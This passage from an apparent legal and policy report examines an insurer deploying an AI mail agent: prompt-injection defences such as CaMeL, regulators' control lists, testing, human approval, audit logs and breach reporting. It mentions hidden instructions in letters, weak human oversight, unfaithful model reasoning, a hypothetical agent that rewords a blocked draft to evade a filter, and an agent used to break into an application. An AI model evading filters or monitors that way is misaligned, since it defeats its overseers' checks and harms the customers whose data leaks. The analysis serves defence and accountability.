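CaMeL stops nearly all attacks, but estimates of how much it reduces an agent's usefulness vary widely. *AutoDojo* found that with Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, CaMeL cut attack success from at least 35% to 0.3%, but also cut the share of tasks the agent completed from about 63% to 28%. CaMeL's developers had reported a much smaller drop in 2025, from 84% of tasks to 77%, though the agent used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. *ToolFence* found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters, partly because the model has to write longer programs.

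Preparation may explain part of the difference. CaMeL's first model writes the program before it sees any results, so it needs to know in advance what each tool will return. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the system to groups of agents, found that reasonable performance required full descriptions of every tool's output, and describes writing them as a modest, one-time job. That is plausible for an insurer with six internal tools, but less so for an agent that uses many outside services.

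Whether the insurer should use CaMeL could depend on the size of the loss. Suppose each task the agent fails to complete becomes a letter that takes an employee ten minutes to answer. A fall of 35 percentage points would add 35,000 letters a year, or about 5,800 hours of work, while checking every draft by hand would take only 3,300 hours. A fall of seven points would add about 1,200 hours, so CaMeL would then take less work than checking every draft. Benchmark tasks differ from insurance letters, so the insurer would have to measure the loss on its own correspondence.

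CaMeL and *AutoDojo* both assume that a trusted user gives the agent its task, but in the insurer's mailbox, the customer's letter is both the request and the untrusted text. The insurer would have to write the trusted instructions itself, probably as a separate program for each common type of letter. This could be very secure, but it would give up much of the flexibility that makes an agent attractive.

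### Three authorities' lists

The Spanish, Hong Kong and Singapore authorities largely agree on which controls to consider. They differ more in detail and emphasis.

| Control | AEPD | PCPD | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identity checks, short-lived credentials | No administrator accounts for agents | Unique identity, central register, permissions limited by time or session |
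| Access | Least privilege, limits for each step | Minimum rights, possibly set by department | Least privilege, no write access to sensitive databases unless strictly needed |
| Filtering | Removal of unnecessary data and metadata at each stage | Safeguards before, during and after deployment | Input checks, filtering of sensitive data at the connection to tools |
| Memory | Division, expiry, cleaning and an off switch | Maximum retention periods, regular manual review | Limits on memory that agents share |
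| Tools | Catalogue of permitted services | Security-checked plugins from official sources | List of trusted servers, strict input formats |
| Outgoing data | User action required for transfers to third parties or mass sending, where necessary | Human control over high-stakes transfers to third parties | Filtering of sensitive data at the connection to tools |
| Isolation | Confined environments, chosen according to risk | Separation from local devices or servers | Closed environments, especially for running code |
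| Limits during use | Maximum steps and circuit breakers | Alerts and follow-up checks | Limits on tool use |

The AEPD says the most about memory, and IMDA says the most about identity. The PCPD gives more practical advice on installing and removing an agent, including backups and cleaning up the system afterwards. Much of its checklist would suit a small business that has downloaded an agent but has no security team.

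The PCPD and the AEPD give different advice on updates. The PCPD tells organisations to use the latest official version, because older ones may contain known security flaws. The AEPD wants the deployer to decide when each update takes effect, because a new version may behave differently or use data in new ways. An insurer can follow both by installing security fixes quickly and testing a new model before letting it answer customers.

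The lists offer measures to choose from rather than a compulsory set. The AEPD warns against piling up controls without evidence that they work, which it calls security theatre. A claimant would therefore need to do more than point to one missing measure. The insurer should be able to say which failure each control prevents and what it has done about the failures that remain.

### What a deployer can hardly justify leaving out

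Several of these measures are old practices in ordinary software, including a separate account for each agent, access to only the files it needs, expiring credentials, a list of permitted recipients, and a limit on how many steps the agent can take. Most deployers could also switch off long-term memory or divide it by customer. These controls impose some burden, particularly where old databases cannot restrict access to single files. But an insurer that left them out when its software already supported them would struggle to show that the burden outweighed the risk.

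There is some evidence that companies already work this way, though it comes from case studies that IMDA selected, not from a survey. The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, by default confines agents built into its suppliers' software to those suppliers' systems. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, gives its internal agents broad access to information but its public-facing agent a separate, selected set of data. Singapore's government technology agency did not allow its first coding agents to connect to outside tools through MCP, the common connection standard. These examples show that such restrictions are practical, though they do not establish a custom. A claimant could use them much as Hand used the few tugs that carried radios.

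Reasonable care may require some checks on outgoing messages but not others. An insurer handling medical reports should probably compare the names and policy numbers in each message with the recipient's file, because this check is cheap. Software that judges whether a disclosure is appropriate in context is much less dependable, and a court should not treat going without it as careless unless there is evidence that it would have worked.

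CaMeL and similar systems are still experimental for most deployers, because the number of tasks agents complete with them varies widely. An insurer would not be careless merely for not adopting one. It would find it harder to defend an agent that combined all three properties of the Rule of 2 and was protected only by a resistant model and a text filter. Both protections have failed in published tests, and the insurer had the simpler option of having an employee approve the replies.

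## Assessment, testing and human supervision

Having an employee approve the agent's replies helps only if the employee notices the bad ones. The insurer also has to know what the agent is likely to get wrong, and how often, to decide which replies need checking. Privacy law requires some deployers to do part of this assessment in writing before the agent starts.

### When the law requires an assessment

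An impact assessment is a documented analysis, made before processing starts, of its risks to the people whose data an organisation uses. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) gives the GDPR's trigger as processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Article 35 names three cases that always qualify:

- large-scale use of health data, other specially protected data or criminal records;
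- systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places.

The insurer probably needs an assessment because it handles medical reports on a large scale, whether an agent or a clerk opens them. The AEPD accepts that agents are a new technology, but it thinks the need for a full assessment depends on the type of agent and the processing it supports. An agent that picks out public events likely to interest employees might not need one, but the same agent would if it settled injury claims. This seems right, because Article 35 is about what an organisation does with personal data rather than the software it uses.

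The AEPD expects a controller that adds an agent to existing processing to repeat its risk management and review any existing assessment, even if it does not carry out a full assessment. The insurer's old assessment probably assumed that a clerk would read one file and write one letter. It would not have covered the copies that go to the model provider, the agent's memory or replies sent without anyone reading them. Some risks may fall, for example because fewer employees see each medical report.

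In a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR, the controller must describe the processing and its purposes, examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people, and set out measures to deal with them. If a high risk remains despite those measures, the controller must consult the regulator before the processing starts. An insurer, for example, could write that its agent might retrieve another customer's diagnosis from memory, estimate how likely that is, and explain why the company has switched off memory for routine letters. It would be of little use to write only that "the AI may make mistakes".

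California's rules, which took effect on 1 January 2026, require a risk assessment for a list of activities instead of applying a general test of high risk. The National Law Review's *CalPrivacy Highlights Regulatory Changes for 2026* (2025) mentions targeted advertising, selling personal information and processing sensitive information. JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* adds training certain automated decision systems. A gym chain whose agent reads members' messages about their injuries would probably need an assessment, because health information counts as sensitive.

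The gym chain would have to state a specific purpose, list the data and recipients, and weigh the benefits against the harms, taking safeguards into account. The law firm Littler points out that employees whose jobs involve the processing must take part in the assessment. This rule is sensible for agents because a clerk may know, for example, that a father and son with the same name often get each other's letters. Littler also notes that a GDPR assessment covers many of the same points.

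California businesses must finish the assessment before starting a new activity. They must also assess existing processing by the end of 2027 (Loeb & Loeb, 2025). They have to review each assessment every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, and adding an agent would often count as one. By 1 April 2028 they must send the regulator a summary and confirm that they completed the work (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025). The regulator or the attorney general can also demand the full report (Future of Privacy Forum, *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief*, 2025).

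### Testing software that does not repeat itself

Many of the probabilities in an assessment are guesses until someone runs the agent. The AEPD recommends "golden tests", which compare a system's results on fixed cases with known correct results. The insurer could invent a set of letters and list the facts that each reply must and must not contain. It should compare facts rather than wording, because the agent will phrase the same answer differently each time.

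The insurer should test the agent many times on difficult letters, such as those that mention two claims or come from customers with the same name, because the results may change from one run to the next. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a language model labelled software tools by what they could do, such as spend money or delete files. Over ten runs, ten clear-cut tools got the same labels every time, but five of ten difficult ones got action labels that varied between runs. The model's own confidence was not a reliable warning, since sending low-confidence labels to a person reduced the share of forbidden tools that could run without review only from 14% to 11%.

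The insurer also needs adversarial tests, in which testers hide instructions in letters and attachments and revise the ones that fail. Testing only with a fixed list of old attacks would make the agent look safer than it is, as the results for text filters showed.

Suppose that the insurer runs 300 test letters and finds no leak. If the agent leaked on a fraction p of letters, the chance of 300 clean results would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

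(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The leak rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. If the agent answers 1,000 emails a day, these 300 runs cannot rule out up to ten leaks a day, though the true number may be much lower. Ruling out more than one leak a day would take about 3,000 clean runs.

This calculation assumes that the test letters resemble live mail and that the runs are independent. If the insurer ran 30 letters ten times each, and whether a leak occurred depended entirely on the letter, it would have only 30 independent tests. The upper bound would then be about 9.5%, or 95 leaks a day. A random sample can also miss rare letters. If one letter in 200 comes from a customer who shares a name with someone else, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none. The insurer therefore needs a random sample to estimate the overall rate and a separate set of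 difficult letters to find faults, although neither can show what a future attacker will write.

The test is more realistic if the agent drafts replies to real mail while employees continue to write the letters that go out. The AEPD suggests a similar observation mode, in which agents watch how people work before adapting their responses, and recommends starting with lower-risk tasks.

Test results apply only to the version tested. After each model update, the insurer should rerun the fixed cases, the repeated runs and the attacks in a closed environment, and keep the old version available in case the new one does worse. It should also retest the agent after changing its instructions or tools. An agent that stores past cases can change without any update, so tests from its first week are weak evidence of how it will behave a year later.

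Reasonable care probably does not require 3,000 runs in every deployment. But software can score most of the results, so most of the effort goes into writing good test cases. An insurer that lets an agent send medical information unsupervised after 300 clean runs would have only weak evidence that this was safe.

### Approval, monitoring and review

A person can approve an action before the agent takes it, monitor the agent while it works, or review its actions afterwards. Only approval can reliably stop a letter from being emailed to the wrong person, because the insurer may be unable to recall it. Monitoring may let an employee stop a fault before it affects many customers. Later review can reveal a pattern, such as errors that all involve one claim form, but it comes too late to protect the first person affected.

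The AEPD recommends requiring approval when an agent does something unusual, such as opening a database outside its task. It also suggests requiring approval before high-impact or irreversible actions, and gives sending communications as an example of an irreversible action. Read literally, this would cover every letter the insurer's agent sends. It would be more practical to require approval for letters that contain health data or attachments, and to review a sample of the rest. The ICO is unsure whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively, and thinks they may have to rely on other agents to do it.

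The reviewer's options also matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents let a person either confirm a proposed action or take back control to change its details and add context. The insurer would do better with the second option, because an employee who can only accept or reject a letter cannot delete the one sentence that mentions a diagnosis.

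### How well people supervise agents

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output more than it deserves, weakens human supervision. So does approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants fixed only 28 of these 71 errors, even though the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they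 did not. Stronger programmers did better, but people with more experience of AI agents did not. An insurer should therefore choose reviewers who understand claims, and should not rely on the reviewers' own judgment of how well they are doing.

In Yan's main experiment, which is closer to office work, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time, and approved reading private messages about a third of the time. They took an average of 142 seconds for all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

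Another group in the experiment set rules in advance and saw fewer prompts, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Reducing prompts may therefore not be enough to make people more careful. However, the groups' prompts were not fully comparable, because this group's rules determined which actions they saw.

The clearest figures on fatigue come from Anthropic's tests of Claude Code, its coding agent. According to the software vendor Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 89%. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison, since it used its safety data to justify making automatic review the default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* also reports that users approve 97% of permission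 prompts, but this is weaker evidence because most of the prompts were probably for safe commands.

Carelessness is only one explanation for these results. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners may keep giving approval because they are tired and under pressure to deliver, not because they trust the agent more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, approval was automatic, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goals and judge the agent's safety at the same time.

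*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that a reviewer may also need information beyond the action shown on the screen. A letter about a knee injury can look normal to an employee who does not have the customer's file open. People may be even less likely to notice a problem when an attacker controls the agent. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants across nine scenarios noticed that their agent was compromised.

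None of these experiments measured trained clerks checking insurance letters, and the insurer's clerks might do considerably better. The insurer can find out by adding invented letters with known errors to the approval queue and counting how many the clerks catch. The AEPD recommends regularly auditing how effective human supervision is.

The result could change the calculation under the Hand formula. In the earlier example, approval cost £60,000 a year and prevented three-quarters of an expected loss of £120,000. If clerks caught only 40% of the leaks, approval would prevent only £48,000 of that loss and would no longer be worth its cost. The insurer would still have to consider whether showing clerks the customer's file beside the draft, or sending them fewer but riskier letters, would work better for the same money.

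### When a reviewer counts in law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to health data.

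Refusing to pay for someone's surgery could be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, but telling a customer when the next premium is due is not. An insurer cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the agent recommends. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid the rule by adding a nominal final step.

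The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules allow more of these decisions, but require organisations to tell people about them and let those affected make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

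The UK rules remain strict for health data. To let an agent refuse a claim based on medical reports, the insurer would need to have the customer's explicit consent or meet a substantial public interest condition. If it relied on the public interest condition, it would also have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract or that the law required or authorised it. Having a competent employee make the decision would often be simpler.

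The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) contains draft guidance on when human involvement is meaningful. Chambers explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A&O Shearman reports that the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight.

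From 1 January 2027, California's rules on automated decisions apply to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, a definition quoted in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

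The AEPD has the most detailed criteria, asking whether reviewers have authority, training and independence from pressure, whether they guard against automation bias, and whether they have enough time and information for each decision. These criteria come from the law on significant decisions, but they are also a sensible test of whether human approval of ordinary letters is a real safeguard. For example, even a conscientious reviewer who sees only the draft letter cannot tell whose diagnosis it contains.

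If an insurer's AI agent drafts 1,000 replies a day and each takes two minutes to check, the insurer would need five full-time reviewers. One reviewer working seven and a half hours would have 27 seconds for each draft. That might be enough to confirm a premium date, but not to compare a medical letter with a claim file. If the insurer knew this and still relied on one reviewer, it would be hard to argue that human approval was a reasonable precaution.

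## Logs, audits and breach reporting

An insurer that relies on human approval may have to show that an employee approved a particular letter and how long the employee spent on it. It will also want to know why the agent wrote the letter. The action log has to record these details at the time, because nobody can add them reliably afterwards.

### What a log must contain

Suppose the customer with policy 1187 writes about an unpaid physiotherapy bill and receives the diagnosis of the customer with policy 5420. In this version of the example, the diagnosis came from the agent's memory of past cases. The table lists the fields a good log would hold and what the insurer could not establish without each one.

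| Field | Entry for the misdirected letter | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The email from customer 1187, with its attachments | Whether a hidden instruction caused the disclosure |
| Data retrieved | File 1187, and an old case about customer 5420 | Whether the diagnosis came from a policy file or from memory |
| Tool calls with parameters | A file search for "1187", a memory search for "unpaid physiotherapy", and a send command | Whether the agent requested the wrong record or the database returned it by mistake |
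| Output | The full reply and the address it went to | Which details leaked, and to whom |
| Model version | The exact model and the instructions in force that day | Whether a recent update caused the error, and whether it would happen again |
| Permissions | Read access to all past cases, and power to send without approval | Whether an access control failed or the insurer had never set one |
| Responsible person | The claims manager who authorised unattended replies | Who accepted the risk and who could have stopped the agent |

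A mail server usually keeps only the output, which would prove the leak but not its cause.

Log entries also have to be linked to one another. Guda and colleagues describe a consumer credit business that logged its agents' tool calls but could not match them to customers' cases. The company then added a case number to every tool call, which meant changing each tool's interface. In the paper's recommended design, the software numbers the events within each case, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. It also records each tool call before carrying it out. If the evidence for a decision is incomplete, the case goes to an employee.

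An internal audit at the same business found that the agents had demanded unnecessary checks from customers because their document store contained an out-of-date policy. The insurer's log should therefore record the version of any internal rules the agent consulted, as well as the model version.

### Tamper-evidence

A log is tamper-evident if someone who checks it can detect later changes. The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character of the text gives a different fingerprint. The software calculates the fingerprint h of each log entry e from that entry and the fingerprint before it:

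hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 40, the stored fingerprint for that entry no longer matches, and the mismatch carries through to every later entry. An administrator with full control of the log could still recalculate the fingerprints from entry 40 onwards. The insurer can guard against this by having the software sign entries with a key the administrator does not hold, or by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every evening.

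These methods protect a record only once the software has written it. If the software never logged the memory search, the chain will still be intact, so checking it won't reveal the omission.

### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

Many agents also log the model's stated reasoning, but the model generates this text just as it generates its answer, and the text may not describe what led to the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old and newer ones may do better, but an investigator reading a single explanation still cannot tell whether it is accurate.

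The insurer can get better evidence than the model's stated reasoning by rerunning the same model on the same email, say 50 times with the old case in memory and 50 times without it. If the diagnosis appears in 30 of the replies with the old case and in none of the others, the memory is very probably the cause. The insurer can run this test only if the log contains the input, the retrieved data and the model version, and if the provider still offers that version. The stated reasoning is useful mainly for suggesting which explanations to test.

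### The *Auditable Agents* framework

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from a case much like the insurer's. An office agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the next day the recipient reports that it disclosed something it should not have. The paper defines auditability as a property of the system: it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct an action, check it against policy and assign responsibility. Auditing is the work of doing so. Auditability has five dimensions:

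- **Action recoverability:** the log contains enough detail to reconstruct what the agent did. A record of a database call without its parameters or results is not enough.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** the log includes retries, blocked attempts, approvals and handovers.
- **Policy checkability:** an auditor can decide from the log whether the agent complied with a given rule.
- **Responsibility attribution:** the log links an action to everyone and everything involved, from the user to the outside service.
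- **Evidence integrity:** the log is protected against undetected changes.

According to the paper's survey of earlier work, existing tools are weakest on lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity. Suppose the insurer's outgoing filter blocks a draft that names customer 5420, and the agent rewrites it to say "another patient with your injury". If the log contains only the letter that was sent, an auditor cannot tell that the agent got around the filter.

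The paper also proves that if a log never records a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule. An insurer that requires an employee to approve every letter containing health data must therefore log each approval and mark which letters contain health data. The framework covers only rules that software can check mechanically, so it does not yet cover a rule such as "Do not disclose anything that could identify a customer".

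Nian and colleagues divide the available mechanisms into three classes, according to when they operate, and provide some evidence for each.

Before deployment, *detect* mechanisms examine code and settings for gaps, such as a mail tool that keeps no log. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Almost two-thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These findings are only indirect evidence about logging, but a system that does not check its tools' input is unlikely to keep trustworthy logs of their use.

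While the agent is running, *enforce* mechanisms intercept each tool call, then allow it, block it or hold it for a person to review, and write a signed record in every case. In a test, a program called Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond.

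After an incident, *recover* mechanisms reconstruct events from the remaining evidence. The team's method hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor with the key can work out which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test without agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21% to 24%, which is better than the alternatives' 4% at most but too unreliable to settle a dispute. The method would also be little help to the insurer, which already knows which agent wrote the letter and needs to know where the diagnosis came from.

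The Aegis result is the most relevant to reasonable care, because it undermines the argument that keeping proper records would slow an agent down. The other burdens are larger. If the insurer's agent makes 5,000 tool calls a day, a false alarm rate of 1.2% would give employees about 60 harmless calls to review each day. The team acknowledges that the evidence is limited, because it built all three tools itself, tested each one separately, and did not fully audit a working deployment.

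### Who should build the log and who should run it

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) makes auditability one of ten principles for managing agents. Authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it works and afterwards. Developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and give users a way to see what the agent did for them. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs from tampering, and set up alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the records consistent.

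This division is sensible, but it leaves the deployer dependent on the developer, because an insurer cannot switch on a log field that its supplier never built. The insurer needs to ask what the agent records before buying it, and Nian and colleagues' "Auditability Card" would be a convenient way to do so. The card has six questions, one for each dimension and one about what happens when logs are missing. A deployer that didn't ask before buying would be in a poor position to blame the supplier for an incomplete log.

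### Legal duties to keep logs

The GDPR does not expressly require a controller to log every action of its software. But the controller must be able to demonstrate compliance, which is hard to do without a log when an agent sends letters by itself. Article 33(5) expressly requires the controller to document every personal data breach, including those it does not have to report, with the facts, the effects and the steps it took in response.

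HIPAA's Security Rule comes closer to an ordinary logging duty. Its audit controls standard requires organisations to "record and examine" activity in systems that contain electronic health data, so a hospital must review its logs as well as keep them.

Under US law, a lender that refuses credit has to give the applicant specific and accurate reasons, and a record of events may not be enough to support them. Guda and colleagues found that agent software produced logs good enough for fixing faults, but none of it recorded each decision in a way that could support those reasons. To do that, they had to record the messages between agents as well as the calls to each model.

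The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rules, but only for systems it classes as high-risk.

| Provision | Who must comply | What it requires | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 5(2) and 24 | Controller | Ability to demonstrate compliance | No fixed period |
| GDPR, Article 33(5) | Controller | A record of every personal data breach | No fixed period |
| HIPAA audit controls | Healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors | Recording and examination of system activity | No explicit period for raw logs; six years for required documentation |
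| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider of a high-risk system | A system that can log events automatically throughout its lifetime | See Articles 19 and 26 |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider of a high-risk system | Retention of the logs under its control | At least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Retention of the logs under its control | At least six months |

None of the AI Act's three logging articles applies yet. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU had already postponed the high-risk rules through an amending regulation dated 8 July and in force from 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring,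 and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The technical standards are also late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Many office agents will remain outside these rules even after 2027. The Act does not define agents, and it classifies systems mainly by what a company uses them for. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent that answers customers' questions and processes refunds normally triggers only the Act's transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. So is a customer service agent that a company builds into its credit decisions, or into its risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, which are the only insurance uses Annex III covers.

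The insurer's mail agent would therefore have no logging duty under the AI Act while it answers questions about claims, but it would probably have one if it helped set the price of health insurance. This is odd, because the agent could leak the same medical reports in both jobs. The high-risk list is mainly based on whether decisions affect people's lives, not on how much an agent can read. For most office agents, any duty to keep logs will have to come from data protection law and the ordinary duty of care. Six months of logs is still a useful reference point, because the legislature considered it a tolerable minimum for more regulated systems.

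### Full logs and data minimisation

If the insurer kept every field in the table in full, its log would become a second archive of sensitive data, like British Airways' forgotten test logs, and would bypass the access limits on the original files. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs are a target for attackers and need separate protection.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with data minimisation but do not work out a solution. Several compromises seem workable for an insurer.

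The insurer could log references to files instead of their contents. The entry for the misdirected letter would record that the agent opened version 3 of case 5420, but would not include the diagnosis. This works only if the insurer keeps old versions of its files. If an employee later corrected the case and the database kept only the corrected text, nobody could show what the agent had read.

The insurer could also log a fingerprint of the content. The reference design in Guda and colleagues' paper does this for each tool's inputs and outputs. If the original file still exists, the insurer can recalculate its fingerprint to prove that the agent received exactly that text. A fingerprint is not anonymous, though. Someone who knows that a field holds a date of birth can calculate the fingerprint of every possible date and look for the match. Adding a secret random value to each entry before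 calculating the fingerprint prevents this.

Some content has no other home, including the agent's drafts and the text of its searches. The insurer could keep these in full for a short period, in a separate store that only a few investigators can open, and log every visit to that store. A deletion schedule might look like this:

- full drafts and search text for 30 days;
- references, tool names, approvals and fingerprints for 12 months;
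- everything connected to a suspected incident until the insurer has dealt with it.

If the hash chain contains only fingerprints, the insurer can delete a draft after 30 days and still prove that nobody has altered the remaining entries. The insurer should look at its own complaints before choosing a retention period, because 30 days would be too short if customers usually took two months to complain. Medlab's firewall logs covered a single hour, which was plainly too short. Litigation can also oblige a company to keep material that it would otherwise delete.

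Logging references to records instead of copying their contents, and restricting who can read the logs, cost little enough that most deployers should do both. An insurer that copied whole medical reports into a log open to its entire IT department would find it hard to argue that accountability required this.

### When a mistaken disclosure must be reported

Under the GDPR, the insurer must notify the regulator of a personal data breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is likely to be high, the insurer must also tell the people affected without undue delay.

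If the agent sends a customer's psychiatric diagnosis to a stranger, the insurer should notify the regulator and will probably have to tell the customer too. If it sends a premium reminder to the right customer's old address and the letter comes back unopened, the insurer probably only needs to enter it in the breach record. Sending file contents to the model provider under a proper contract is not a breach, because the insurer authorised it, but sending them to a translation service that the agent found by itself could well be.

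The insurer has to notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, which may be later than when the agent sent the letter. Under 2023 guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. It can carry out a short investigation first. In one of the Board's examples, which is very close to the insurer's case, someone reports having received another customer's data by accident and supplies evidence, so the controller is aware at once. If the recipient calls on Friday afternoon and emails a copy of the letter, the insurer has until about the same time on Monday.

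If an automated check flags the letter on Friday night and nobody reads the alert until Monday, the insurer is probably not reasonably certain of a breach over the weekend. But leaving alerts unread gains an insurer little, because the Board expects controllers to have measures to establish promptly whether a breach has occurred, and the ICO treated Capita's slow response to an alert as a security failure in itself. HIPAA deals with the problem more directly, because its 60-day limit for telling patients runs from the day the organisation knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence.

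If the model provider discovers the fault while acting as a processor, it must tell the insurer without undue delay. The Board treats the insurer as aware once the provider has told it.

The notification has to give the approximate number of people and records affected, which can be difficult to estimate when an agent made the mistake. One misdirected letter may be the only one, or just the first that anyone has reported. Suppose the faulty memory search had been in use for 30 days and the agent sent 1,000 letters a day. Reading all 30,000 letters at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours. If the log lists the data retrieved for each letter, an employee can search for every case where the memory returned another customer's data, and read only those letters. The GDPR allows the insurer to supply details in stages, so it should not delay the first notice to finish counting.

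### The breach reported in Spain

In September 2026 the AEPD announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach involving an attack by an AI agent. Francisco Pérez Bes explains in the AEPD post *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* that a third party used the agent to attack the organisation. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent*, could wrongly suggest that a company's own agent had leaked data.

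The agent searched generic files for weaknesses and logged in. It then looked for flaws in the application by itself, found one, and was able to change personal data and open invoices. The AEPD has not named the organisation or the model, and does not explain how the agent got a working login. Its account comes from the organisation's notification, which it has not yet analysed. The AEPD also warned that one notification does not establish a trend, and that the use of a particular model does not mean its provider suffered a breach.

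The case therefore matters to deployers as potential targets, and is not evidence of how often their own agents over-share. Constantin reports that the AEPD wants organisations to cover AI-supported attacks explicitly in their risk analyses and to check whether response procedures designed for manual attacks are fast enough. If an insurer's own agent uses a shared account, an investigator may be unable to tell the agent's searches from an intruder's. This attacker could also alter data, so to restore it the insurer would need a record of the earlier values as well as a log of which files someone opened.

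### Proposed changes to the reporting rules

The EU may soon relax its breach reporting rules. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require controllers to notify regulators only of breaches likely to cause a high risk. The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the Council also wants longer deadlines and a review of which breaches companies must report, but that no obligation has changed yet. The Council must still negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). For now, a deployer should plan for 72 hours. An EU amendment would not change the UK's separate version of the GDPR.

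A longer deadline would do little harm, since an extra day may give an insurer time to search its logs properly. The higher threshold is harder to assess. It would spare regulators many reports of trivial errors, such as a premium reminder sent to the wrong customer. But agents may often leak small amounts of data in individual letters to customers, and each leak might fall below the threshold even if the same fault caused hundreds of them. The Commission's proposal would keep the duty to record every breach internally, but an insurer that looked at each letter separately could miss the pattern, and the regulator might never see it.

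## Proving fault, causation and damage

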